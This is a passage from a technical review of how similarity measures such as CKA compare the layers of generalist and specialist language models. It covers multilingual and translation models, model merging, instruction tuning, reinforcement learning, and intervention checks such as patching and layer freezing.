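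To test what happens when a language has little training data, they also cut the text for one language at a time to 10% and retrained both the generalist and the specialist. Signatures for English and French, which had close relatives among the other languages, barely changed. Those for Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese dropped from about 0.3 to nearly 0 above the embedding layer. Related languages probably help, though the experiment covers only five languages. Because both models changed, it also doesn't show which one caused the drop. Comparing the new generalist with the original specialist would help.

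### Predicting performance and recovering families

Zhao and colleagues tested whether signatures predict performance by correlating the average signatures with published scores on XTREME, a set of nine multilingual tasks. The table gives the correlations with XLM-R's scores, using F1 for the question-answering tasks.

| Task | Languages | Embedding layer | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
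| Inference (XNLI) | 12 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Paraphrase (PAWS-X) | 7 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Part of speech | 22 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Named entities | 22 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Question answering (XQuAD) | 10 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Question answering (MLQA) | 7 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Question answering (TyDiQA) | 6 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Sentence retrieval (BUCC) | 4 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
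| Sentence retrieval (Tatoeba) | 21 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

For XLM-R, layer 6 has a higher correlation than layer 12 on six of the nine tasks, although Zhao and colleagues state that the final layers have the highest correlation for most tasks. The embedding layer also has a higher correlation than layer 12 on five tasks, even though it has no information about context. Signatures may therefore predict performance partly because they reflect how well the vocabulary covers a language. The part-of-speech and named-entity results are the most reliable, because they cover 22 languages. With only four languages, even a correlation of 0.91 is not statistically significant.

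The researchers also grouped languages by the similarity of their signatures and compared the resulting tree with the families that linguists recognise. In the tree based on all words at layer 6, the Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages mostly formed groups, but Estonian and Finnish appeared among the Slavic languages, and Dutch was separate from the other Germanic ones.

A second tree averaged the distances over the grammatical categories other than part of speech. It correctly grouped Arabic with Hebrew, and the researchers consider it a better fit. But whenever a language lacked annotations for a category, they set its distance to every other language in that category to 1. Galician, a Romance language, ended up beside Indonesian and Vietnamese, and none of the three had annotations for any category other than part of speech and polarity. The second tree therefore partly reflects which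 annotations exist, which makes it weaker evidence than the first.

### Whether languages share the middle layers

Earlier studies measured how similarly models represent different languages and got conflicting results. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) applied SVCCA to one translation model covering 103 languages, using about 3,000 parallel sentences. When the model translated into English, its representations of different source languages became more similar in higher layers of the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. Languages clustered by family even when their scripts differed. For example, Serbian in Cyrillic and Croatian in Latin letters were nearest neighbours from the embedding layer onwards.

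When the model translated the same English sentence into different languages, its states for that sentence became less similar at higher encoder layers. Some of this divergence is unavoidable, because the inputs differed only in a token naming the target language, so their similarity started near 1 and could only fall.

Kudugunta and colleagues also fine-tuned the model separately on 12 language pairs and compared each fine-tuned version with the original. Representations changed little for languages with plenty of training data and for languages related to the one used for fine-tuning. Where SVCCA similarity fell, translation quality usually fell too. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) criticizes earlier work for not quantifying its findings for each language and for paying little attention to knowledge transfer. The fine-tuning experiment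 partly answers this criticism because it links a change in similarity to a measured loss of quality.

Two studies of multilingual BERT have conflicting results. According to Zhao and colleagues, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) used CCA and found that similarity between languages fell steadily to the final layer. *First Align, then Predict* (Muller, Elazar and colleagues, 2021) used CKA on parallel sentences and found that similarity rose until a middle layer, then fell. Zhao and colleagues cite both results as support for their own.

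*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Conneau, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared separately trained monolingual BERT models by computing CKA on parallel sentences in English and each of French, German, Russian and Chinese. Representations of the two languages were only slightly more similar within a bilingual model than between two monolingual models, with random encoders as a lower bound. A lot of cross-lingual similarity can therefore arise without joint training. The similarity was highest in the first few layers. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) adds that it was lowest in the last few, perhaps because predicting a hidden word requires language-specific information.

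| Comparison | Measure | Pattern across depth |
|---|---|---|
| Source languages in a translation encoder | SVCCA | Similarity rises to the top |
| Languages in multilingual BERT | CCA | Similarity falls to the final layer |
| Languages in multilingual BERT | CKA | Similarity rises, then falls |
| Monolingual BERTs in different languages | CKA | Similarity is highest in the first few layers |
| Multilingual model and monolingual specialists | PARAFAC2 | Average signature falls, and languages are closest at layer 6 |

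The difference between the translation encoder and the BERT models probably comes from their design. The top of a translation encoder passes its states to a decoder, which produces the words, and training with a shared target language favors similar representations of the source languages. BERT's top layer has to predict words in the input language. The PARAFAC2 study also measures a different kind of similarity, because a generalist can represent French much as the French specialist does without representing it like Finnish.

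The two studies of multilingual BERT could conflict because they used different measures. If languages shared a few strong directions in the middle layers, CKA would give those directions more weight than CCA would. But the studies may differ in their text or choice of tokens, which could also explain the conflict. Computing both measures on the same hidden states would test whether the measure is responsible.

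Similarity scores alone don't show what languages share. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) used CKA to compare words with their translations and found higher scores for more closely related languages. But layers with high CKA similarity could perform quite differently on tests of word meaning.

### Translation specialists and merging

In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) made specialists by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model. They fine-tuned it separately for each direction of translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. They then computed linear CKA separately on the source sentence and the translation.

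For translation from English, the table gives each specialist's average CKA with the other three.

| Specialist | Source, layer 36 | Translation, layer 35 | Translation, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| English to Bengali | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| English to Tamil | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| English to Telugu | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Gain and colleagues conclude that the models still represent English similarly but generate the target languages in incompatible ways. The scores alone don't establish this, because in their formula each specialist processes text for its own language pair, so both models receive English source sentences but their translations are in different languages. For translation into English, the English side again scores higher, at 0.78–0.89 versus 0.43–0.62 for the source languages.

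Comparing each specialist with the parent avoids this problem, because both process the same text. At layer 36, their CKA on the translated text was only 0.15–0.29 when the target was an Indian language, compared with 0.69–0.82 when it was English. Fine-tuning therefore did change how the model represents the Indian languages when translating into them.

The location of the drop is less certain. If the researchers used the hidden states returned by the Hugging Face library without changing them, only layer 36 is normalised, which could account for some of the drop at that layer.

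The study's averages for groups of layers are also hard to reconcile with its scores for individual layers. For English sources, the average between specialists over layers 28–36 is 0.83, but every specialist scores above 0.95 at layers 34, 35 and 36. For both to be true, layers 28–33 would have to average about 0.76, well below the layers on either side.

Gain and colleagues use the CKA results to explain why merging the specialists works poorly. Merging combines models without further training. In its simplest form, it adds a weighted sum of their changes to the parent's weights $\theta_0$:

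$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

If the specialists' last layers represent translations in incompatible ways, combining their weights may not work well for any of the specialists. High CKA doesn't guarantee that combining them will work, because CKA ignores rotations of the hidden states, while adding weights requires the neurons to correspond across models.

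The table gives the average BLEU score for the best of the four merging methods tested in each case. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the share of the specialists' improvement over the parent that remained after merging.

| Direction | Parent | Separate specialists | Best merged model | One model trained on all four | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
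| Four Indian languages to English | 10.8 | 32.6 | 22.1 | 17.9 | 52% |
| English to the same four languages | 2.3 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 11.2 | 8% |
| English to German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian | 19.4 | 24.8 | 20.9 | 24.8 | 27% |

Merging works much better when the specialists share a target language, as the CKA results suggest. The parent model's weakness in the Indian languages explains only part of the failure, because merging also lost most of the improvement for target languages that the parent already handled better. Lack of capacity can't explain that loss, since one model trained on all four of those pairs matched the separate specialists.

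The researchers then replaced the merged model's final layers with those of the specialist for the target language. For translation into the Indian languages, replacing only layer 36 raised average BLEU from 3.6 to 4.2, and replacing the last five layers raised it to 7.2. Replacing five random earlier layers gave 4.2. The upper layers matter, but restoring layer 36, where CKA collapses, recovers only about 4% of the gap to the specialists. This may be partly because the restored layer was not trained on the hidden states it receives from the merged layers below.

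It is therefore risky to use low CKA at one layer to decide which layers to keep separate. A safer option is to train a LoRA adapter for each language and load the one that matches the language being translated. Separate adapters averaged 18.0 BLEU from English into the Indian languages, almost as high as full fine-tuning, but merging them reduced the average to below 0.1.

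## What it shows about tasks and instruction tuning

*Layer by Layer* makes the most specific claim about where specialisation arises. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen compared an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B with specialists for more than 60 tasks, and sorted the generalist's 32 layers into three groups. Layers 1–9 ("shared layers") hold general representations used for every task, layers 10–15 ("transition layers") make them task-specific, and layers 16–32 ("refinement layers") adjust them for the final prediction. The evidence that the generalist resembles the specialists from the middle layers onwards is fairly good, but the evidence for the shared layers, and for boundaries at exactly those depths, is much weaker.

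### The Flan experiment

The tasks came from Flan 2021, a collection of language data sets rephrased as instructions, with ten templates (different wordings) for each data set. The collection groups similar tasks into 12 clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis. The researchers trained on 11 clusters and held out the last, a miscellaneous group, to test the generalist on unfamiliar tasks.

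The generalist and the specialists were rank-8 LoRA adaptations of the pretrained Llama 2. When training the generalist, the researchers sampled each data set in proportion to its size, but capped the size used for this calculation at 3,000 examples. A data set with 300 examples was therefore sampled a tenth as often as one with 3,000 or 300,000.

For each task, they took the hidden state of the instruction's last token at every layer and computed linear CKA between the generalist and the specialist, and between the parent and the specialist. Including the parent is a clear improvement on the 2022 study of reviews, which did not compare the models with their starting point.

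The generalist learned most of its tasks well. The matching specialist did better on 49 of the 60 scores reported for trained tasks, but usually by only a few points. The generalist also scored higher than the parent on two general tests, rising from 41.3 to 47.8 on MMLU and from 32.8 to 37.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. So for most tasks, a low CKA score would not mean the generalist had failed to learn the task.

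### The pattern behind each group

| Layers | Parent and specialists | Generalist and specialists | Interpretation in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | High | Lower than the parent's score for many tasks | The generalist learns features shared across tasks |
| 10–15 | Lower, and very different between tasks | High for every task | Representations become task-specific |
| 16–32 | Generally lower still, and very different between tasks | Still high, though somewhat less so | The model refines its task-specific representations |

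The parent was already similar to the specialists on the task clusters for closed-book question answering, commonsense reasoning, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis. Its similarity was low for coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), reading comprehension, summarisation, translation and turning structured data into text. The generalist remained similar to the specialists from layer 10 to layer 32 even on tasks where the parent was not, such as translation.

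The researchers conclude that pretraining already encodes the first group of tasks but not the second. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) supports the idea that some task representations exist before instruction tuning. Using a different method, it found attention heads that represent tasks in the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. For most tasks, the base models had fewer of these heads than the instruction-tuned versions, but the heads were largely in the same places.

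The sorting of tasks is less certain, because the parent's score measures how far fine-tuning moved each specialist, which depends on the training settings. *SliceFine* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 7. On two paraphrase data sets, CKA stayed high in the final layer even at larger ranks. On SST-2, a sentiment data set, it fell as the rank grew, especially in the upper layers. Sentiment could therefore look well encoded at one rank and less well encoded at another. The Llama 2 study also doesn't report the parent's accuracy on individual tasks, which would show whether the parent is better at the tasks it supposedly encodes.

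### Clusters, dimensions and readability

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen support the layer groups with three further analyses. They first used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping neighbours together where possible. At layer 1, the maps for the parent and the generalist looked similar. From layer 10 to layer 15, the generalist's task clusters became more distinct than the parent's, and they separated further in later layers. The maps show that the generalist separates tasks, but not that it arranges the examples within a task as a specialist would.

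The researchers also counted the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance at each layer, averaged over tasks. The counts for the parent and the generalist were similar up to layer 9, after which the generalist's was higher. The researchers take this as a sign of more complex task-specific information. The higher count also raises a problem for the main result, because they used plain CKA without debiasing or a shuffled baseline. If the generalist's effective dimension rises along with this count, chance similarity rises at the same layers where the generalist starts to match the specialists.

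To check whether sample size affects CKA, the paper correlates CKA with data size across tasks and reports no clear relationship. Small-sample bias should raise CKA for smaller data sets, which would give a negative correlation. For the generalist, the correlation is 0.00 at layer 10, −0.19 at layer 15 and −0.27 at layer 32. The two nonzero values are in the expected direction, but with about 60 tasks, most of these correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero. Recomputing CKA for the same task on 250, 500 and 1,000 inputs would be a much better test, because tasks differ in many ways besides data size.

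The last analysis used readability formulas, assuming that texts with specialised vocabulary are harder to read. The correlation between the generalist's CKA and the Flesch–Kincaid grade level rose from 0.11 at layer 10 to 0.38 at layer 15 and peaked at 0.43. The parent's correlation never exceeded 0.16. A second formula, the Coleman–Liau index, gave a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models encode more information for tasks with specialised vocabulary.

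This conclusion is doubtful for several reasons:

- Flesch–Kincaid depends on sentence length as well as word length, so a news article with long sentences scores as difficult even if its vocabulary is ordinary.
- Tasks in a cluster often use similar text, so 60 tasks provide far fewer than 60 independent observations. If they were equivalent to 11, one for each trained cluster, a correlation would have to exceed 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level.
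- The generalist's correlation with data size reaches 0.43 at layer 6, as high as the peak for Flesch–Kincaid, yet the researchers treat only the readability result as a finding.

The readability correlations don't locate the boundary precisely either. With Flesch–Kincaid, the correlation climbs fairly steadily from −0.04 at layer 8. Fitting two flat levels to all 32 values puts the best split after layer 12 for Flesch–Kincaid and after layer 11 for Coleman–Liau, both in the middle of the transition group.

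### Unseen tasks

The researchers also compared the generalist with specialists for tasks it had not trained on. The text mentions seven such tasks, though the appendix lists six data sets. The tasks cover conversational question answering, word meaning, question classification, grammatical acceptability and mathematics.

Up to layer 12, the parent was slightly more similar to the specialists than the generalist was on several of these tasks. Above that, the gap closed and the generalist became more similar. Scores varied so much between tasks that the researchers could not identify any transition layers, and they acknowledge that their map does not generalise to unseen tasks.

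They suggest that more general features in the lower layers help instruction-tuned models with new tasks, but the results don't test this. The generalist scored much lower than the specialists, with 4.4% against 35.5% on the mathematics questions and 34.9% against 70.9% on grammatical acceptability, and there are no scores for the parent on these tasks. Even if the generalist did better than the parent, the improvement could come from any layer.

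The unseen tasks are useful as an informal control. If instruction tuning of any kind made a model resemble every specialist, the generalist should have matched the specialists for unseen tasks as closely as those for the tasks it was trained on. It did not, which suggests that the high similarity from layer 10 onwards depends partly on training on the task itself. The unseen tasks may also differ from the training tasks in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with specialists trained on the wrong task.

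### What the shared parent can explain

If the specialists' early layers changed little from those of the shared parent, that would easily explain their high similarity scores with the parent, and the researchers interpret the scores this way. But it cannot explain why, in later layers, the generalist resembles the translation specialists more than the parent does.

The two reported comparisons also limit how similar the generalist can be to the parent, a comparison that the study doesn't report. The angles whose cosines are CKA scores obey the triangle inequality. With $P$ for the parent and $\theta(A,B) = \arccos \mathrm{CKA}(A,B)$,

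$$\theta(E,P) \ge \left|\theta(E,C) - \theta(P,C)\right|.$$

The following scores are invented, but they have the same pattern as the study's results.

| | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and specialist | 0.98 (11°) | 0.60 (53°) |
| Generalist and specialist | 0.85 (32°) | 0.95 (18°) |
| Generalist and parent, highest possible | 0.94 (20°) | 0.82 (35°) |

In the early layer, the specialist's representations are still close to the parent's, so the generalist's must have diverged from both. In the middle layer, the specialist's and generalist's representations have both changed a lot from the parent's, and in similar ways. This is the strongest result in the study, because the two models were trained separately.

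What the generalist and the specialist learned may not be specific to the task. Llama 2 was pretrained to continue text, and both runs taught it to answer an instruction instead. That change might occur in the middle layers of any instruction-tuned model. Comparing the generalist with the summarisation specialist on translation inputs would help to show whether the change is specific to the task, and the researchers had already trained the necessary specialists. If the similarity score were nearly as high as with the translation specialist, the "transition" would be to answering instructions in general.

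High CKA between the parent and a specialist doesn't prove that fine-tuning left a layer unchanged. CKA ignores any vector that fine-tuning adds equally to the activations for every input, and such vectors may account for much of the improvement. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained rank-8 LoRAs on 17 tasks and separated the part of each update that is the same for all inputs. That part alone preserved 87% of the improvement on 14 instruction-tuned models and 85% on three base models. Removing it left 63% and 59%, so the contributions of the two parts overlap. Later layers could turn a constant vector into differences between inputs, so fine-tuning's effect on a task could begin in layers where CKA makes the parent and the specialist appear identical.

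### Why the generalist diverges early

The researchers interpret the generalist's lower similarity in layers 1–9 as a sign that it learned more general features. The scores show only that it learned something different from the specialists, and there are at least two simpler explanations.

One possible explanation is longer training, since the generalist could take ten times as many steps as each specialist, with batches four times as large. Early stopping may have reduced the difference in training length, but the study doesn't report how long each run lasted. Longer training alone wouldn't explain why the generalist then becomes more similar to the specialists in the middle layers, so it is a better explanation for the early layers than for the whole pattern.

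The other possible explanation is the instruction templates. Each data set had ten, so the generalist was trained on more than 500 templates and each specialist on ten. The early layers might change mainly to tell the templates apart, which would be a fairly superficial adaptation and almost the opposite of a shared representation.

Saving checkpoints during the generalist's training would test the first explanation. If the early divergence is absent at 10,000 steps but the later similarity remains, longer training probably caused the divergence. Computing CKA separately for each template would test the second explanation.

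To test directly whether layers 1–9 are "shared", one could check whether different tasks use the same directions in those layers. The CKA scores don't show this, because they would look the same even if the generalist diverged from every specialist in a different way for each task.

The researchers also had the data to check whether CKA tracks ability, by comparing it with the scores for individual tasks. On CB, a small data set that tests whether one text implies another, the generalist was right 49.6% of the time and the specialist 83.2%. If CKA is as high for CB as for other tasks, it does not capture an important difference. If CKA is lower wherever the generalist lags behind, that would support the researchers' interpretation.

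The researchers read the boundaries from boxplots of the scores at each layer and gave no intervals. The plots show differences between tasks, but not the uncertainty about where a transition occurs. With one generalist and one specialist per task, we also can't tell whether another training run would put the transition at layer 10 or layer 13.

### Two opposite readings of high similarity

In the 2022 study of reviews, Zhao and colleagues took high similarity in the lower layers to mean that the generalist stores domain information there, whereas the researchers in the 2024 study of tasks took it to mean that fine-tuning had changed little. By the 2022 reasoning, the untuned Llama 2 would store most of its task-specific information in its early layers, because it most resembles the specialists there.

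*Layer by Layer* interprets similarity in both ways. The parent resembles a paraphrase specialist in the upper layers, so the paper concludes that the parent encodes paraphrase detection. The parent also resembles every specialist in the early layers, so the paper concludes that fine-tuning changed those layers little. Both conclusions can be true, since fine-tuning may change a layer little if it already does what the task needs. But the similarity score doesn't distinguish such a layer from one that the task doesn't use.

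To help decide between the readings, one could also measure the specialist's similarity to its starting model and the generalist's similarity to specialists for other subpopulations. The table shows how to interpret a high score between the generalist and the matching specialist.

| Specialist and its starting model | Generalist and the other specialists | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | As high as with the matching specialist | Training changed little at this layer |
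| Low | As high as with the matching specialist | All the models learned something general |
| Low | Clearly lower than with the matching specialist | The generalist learned something specific to the subpopulation |

The 2022 interpretation can be right only if the lower layers belong in the last row. The review models started from random weights, so a layer that changed little during training could not have learned much about books. The 2022 study reports neither of the two measurements, so its lower layers could belong in any row.

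The 2024 reading of the early layers has better support, because their similarity between the parent and the specialists falls in the "high" category of the first column. "Little change" has a different implication here, though, since Llama 2's early layers may have already learned much that is useful for translation in pretraining, so fine-tuning didn't need to alter it. For the middle and upper layers, the parent's low scores on tasks like translation rule out the first row. Deciding between the other two rows requires a comparison with specialists for other tasks, although the results on unseen tasks slightly favor the last row.

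### Layer maps of newer models

Researchers have since studied the layers of several newer instruction-tuned models, but none of the studies below compares a generalist with specialists for its tasks. Most compare a model before and after tuning, which can show where tuning changes the model but not where the model becomes like a specialist.

In comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models, the changes mostly appear later than layers 10–15, the transition layers in Llama 2. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared released base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2. In the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the end. Llama 2's transition layers would correspond to roughly layers 20–30 of that model, where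 no such transition is visible. In a separate fine-tuning run on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the attention weights also changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models fine-tuned on particular tasks, with the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The Llama 2 results fit this pattern because the parent's similarity to the specialists generally declines with depth. These results give little support to the researchers' statement that the most significant transformations occur in the middle layers.

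Whether a comparison finds a change in the later layers can depend on the inputs. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. On web text, their activations were similar at corresponding depths throughout the network. On prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions, they differed in the later layers. The Llama 2 study used only instructions as inputs, so it can't distinguish changes in how the model processes language from changes in how it responds to a request.

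Runwal and colleagues found that the direction of this effect varies between models. After additional training on mathematics, code and science, CKA at Granite-3.3's final layer was about 0.63 on mathematics problems and 0.89 on general text. Llama 3.1 changed more on web text than on mathematics. Its lowest CKA was 0.71 on web text, at layer 29, and 0.78 on mathematics. They declined to generalize about which layers such training affects.

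Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, used a different measure. Zhou decoded a next-token prediction from every layer of six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and measured how far it was from the model's final prediction. The instruction-tuned models stayed further from their final predictions until later in the network, even when Zhou matched the pairs for final confidence. Zhou then swapped feed-forward layers between the models and found the largest effects in late windows, such as layers 19–31 of Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou notes that these windows overlap with the refinement layers and calls the overlap suggestive. The overlap is weak support, because Zhou defined the late window in advance as roughly the last 40% of the network, which would fall within layers 16–32 of any 32-layer model.

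*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) also divides models into three stages, but assigns them different functions. Shao and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same reasoning problems in different languages. The cosine similarity between two versions of a problem rose in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and fell near the end. The similarity between different problems in the same language followed the reverse pattern. They infer that early layers turn language into concepts, middle layers reason with them, and late layers turn the result back into language.

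This doesn't contradict the Llama 2 map, since a layer could be both language-neutral and task-specific, but it does cast doubt on the name "refinement". One of their plots shows cosine similarities above 0.95 between neighbouring layers from 23 to 28, and they call such layers idle. If the same is true of Llama 2, some of the generalist's high similarity in layers 16–32 is just similarity carried forward from layer 15.

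A boundary may also exist before instruction tuning. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses CKA between a model's own layers to find where its representations change abruptly, and reports that these layers are the most susceptible to change during fine-tuning. Running the same analysis on the untuned Llama 2 would show whether its representations already change abruptly near layer 10.

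| Study | Comparison | Where the main difference lies |
|---|---|---|
| *Layer by Layer* | Generalist and parent with task specialists | Layers 10–15 of 32 |
| Zhao, Gong and colleagues | Base and instruction-tuned models | After layer 56 of 64 in the largest model |
| *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* | Parent and fine-tuned models | Roughly the last tenth |
| *Layers at Similar Depths* | Base and instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B | Later layers, on instructions only |
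| Zhou | Each layer's prediction with the final one | Later layers |
| Shao and colleagues | The same problem in different languages | Early rise, late fall |

### Reinforcement learning

In the study by Runwal and colleagues, reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers instead of on examples to imitate, left CKA almost unchanged. Resampling the 200 inputs hardly altered the CKA scores. Training changed only about 5% of the weights by more than 1%. Scores on science questions still rose, and success on held-out mathematics problems increased from 43.1% to 64.6% for Llama 3.1 and from 61.6% to 83.0% for Nemotron-H.

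The inputs may be partly responsible. The CKA scores come from fixed text, while reinforcement learning rewards what the model writes in response. Differences in how the models reason might appear only in the hidden states of the tokens they generate. But on the same inputs, CKA did detect the earlier stage of training, falling as low as 0.41 in Nemotron-H.

*RL's Razor* also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the base model's structure than supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the neighbour-based version of CKA was 0.94 on Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task. Specialists trained this way could be almost indistinguishable from the base model at every layer, and therefore from any generalist that had also stayed close to it. A score near 1 at every layer would then be very weak evidence about whether the generalist had learned the specialists' tasks.

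## Checking the located layers by intervention

A layer profile can suggest where training changed a model, but researchers have to alter those layers to find out whether the model's performance depends on them. A fine-tuned specialist and its parent are a good pair to start with, because every difference between them comes from fine-tuning.

### Specialists and their parents

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence implies another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical dependencies between words in a sentence. It used representational similarity analysis, a forerunner of CKA. For 5,000 tokens, it computed a table of cosine similarities between every pair of token representations in each model,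 then correlated the two tables. It left out the diagonals, which cause most of CKA's small-sample bias.

On Wikipedia text, the models fine-tuned for implication and question answering differed from the parent mainly in the top layers, while the parser began to diverge around layer 5. A probe for sentence structure also began to do better on the parser at about layer 5, so two quite different measures located the change from parsing at about the same depth. Fine-tuning had much less effect on sentences from outside the training domain.

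Fine-tuning also preserved much of the parent model's structure. Most scores on Merchant and colleagues' probes for linguistic properties fell by only 0.5–2%, similar to the variation between fine-tuning runs. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) likewise concluded in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that fine-tuning adapts the hidden states to the task while largely preserving their original arrangement.

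In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues tested whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are also the ones the task depends on. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six data sets, two each for sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation. These models changed most in the last tenth of their layers, where CKA with the parent model was roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

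### Estimating which connections a task uses

Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find the components that each task depends on. This method treats a model as a network of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge connects one component to a later component that receives its output. The method estimates how much worse the model would do if a single edge carried the wrong information.

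1. Make a corrupted copy of each input without the information the task needs. For sentiment, Li and colleagues masked the words that expressed it, so "a sometimes tedious film" lost the word "tedious". For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation they masked the whole English sentence.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on both versions. For each edge from component $u$ to component $v$, record the difference $\Delta a_{u\to v}$ between what $u$ contributes to $v$'s input on the original text and on the corrupted text.
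3. On the original text, calculate the gradient of a performance score $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $v$'s input. The score here is the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. The gradient measures how much the score would respond to a small change in each dimension of the input.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient and average over the examples $x$:
$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\langle \nabla_v \mathcal{L}(x),\ \Delta a_{u\to v}(x)\rangle\right|.$$
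5. Rank the edges by this score, keep the top 400, and add up their scores in each layer.

For example, suppose corruption changes a head's contribution by $(2, 0)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, 3)$. The estimated effect is $2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 3 = 1$. The score is very sensitive to the second dimension, but this head carries no task information there.

Testing every edge by replacing its contents would take a separate run for each one. The gradient provides estimates for all of them at once, but these are first-order approximations based on treating performance as linear in the input, and they can be poor when the replacement is large.

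The high-scoring edges were concentrated in relatively few layers. Li and colleagues measured this with an entropy that is 1 if every layer has the same total score and 0 if one layer has all of it. The entropy ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, which in a 32-layer model is equivalent to spreading the total evenly over $32^{0.40} = 4$ to $32^{0.74} \approx 13$ layers.

These layers were often not the ones where attention patterns or hidden states had changed most. Li and colleagues call the relationship between change and importance weak, but they judge this from plots and give no correlation coefficient. A rank correlation for each model and data set would show how weak it is.

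Part of the mismatch also comes from the measures. CKA compares accumulated hidden states, whereas edge attribution patching scores the contributions of individual components. An early component can also score highly just for passing the word "tedious" to the rest of the network, which it already did in the parent model. A fairer test would measure how much fine-tuning changed each component's own output, then compare that with its importance.

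Li and colleagues checked the approximation with activation patching, which replaces a model's internal values during a run and measures the effect on its output. They replaced the contributions of the top 400 edges with those from the corrupted run, and did the same for 400 random edges, averaging the results over 20 random draws. Performance fell by 79–86% when they replaced the top edges and by 44–67% when they replaced random ones. The difference was statistically significant for all 12 combinations of model and task they tested.

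So the method finds edges that matter more than average. But the check doesn't directly test the claim about layers, because the random edges came from the whole model. Patching 400 edges in the layers with the lowest CKA would be a better comparison. If that hurt performance as much as patching the top 400, the layers that changed most would be important after all.

The study covers only three kinds of task, and its largest model has 7 billion parameters. The results also depend somewhat on how the researchers corrupted the inputs. In the one setting they checked, replacing the mask with a different word, such as "neutral", gave edge rankings that correlated at 0.71–0.72 with the originals. Still, the findings are a good reason not to treat a drop in CKA near the end of a network as evidence that the task depends on those layers.

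### Freezing layers during training

Freezing a layer keeps its weights fixed while the rest of the model trains. If the model learns just as well with some layers frozen, the weights in those layers didn't have to change, even if their hidden states differ greatly in the layer profile.

One of Touchent and de la Clergerie's French medical models, for example, switched to next-word prediction for most of its training. It reached an average F1 score of 61.6 on eight medical tasks, compared with 58.9 for the baseline that predicted masked words throughout. The CKA comparison suggested that the benefit came from layers 0–7.

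They tested this by repeating the next-word phase with either layers 0–7 or layers 8–14 frozen. They also copied groups of layers from the finished model into the baseline, without further training, and tested the result on one diagnosis task. The original models scored 39.9 and 32.8 on that task.

| Layers | Difference in CKA, compared with a change of seed | Average F1 when frozen | F1 on diagnosis when copied into the baseline |
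|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 5 to 44 times as large | 59.3 | 31.9 |
| 8–14 | About the same | 61.2 | 35.3 |
| 15–21 | About the same | Not tested | 32.4 |

Freezing layers 0–7 removed most of the benefit, while freezing layers 8–14 removed little of it. The two groups are almost the same size, so having fewer layers to train can't explain the difference. This strongly supports the location that CKA suggested, though the late layers might be necessary too. The model with frozen early layers did not differ significantly from the baseline ($p = 0.25$), but this doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

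Copying layers 0–7 into the baseline, by contrast, made it slightly worse, and copying the best group, layers 8–14, recovered only 35% of the gap. Touchent and de la Clergerie's explanation is that the early layers had adapted together with the layers above them, so they didn't work well with the baseline's upper layers. Training needed to change the early layers, but the improvement was not stored in them alone.

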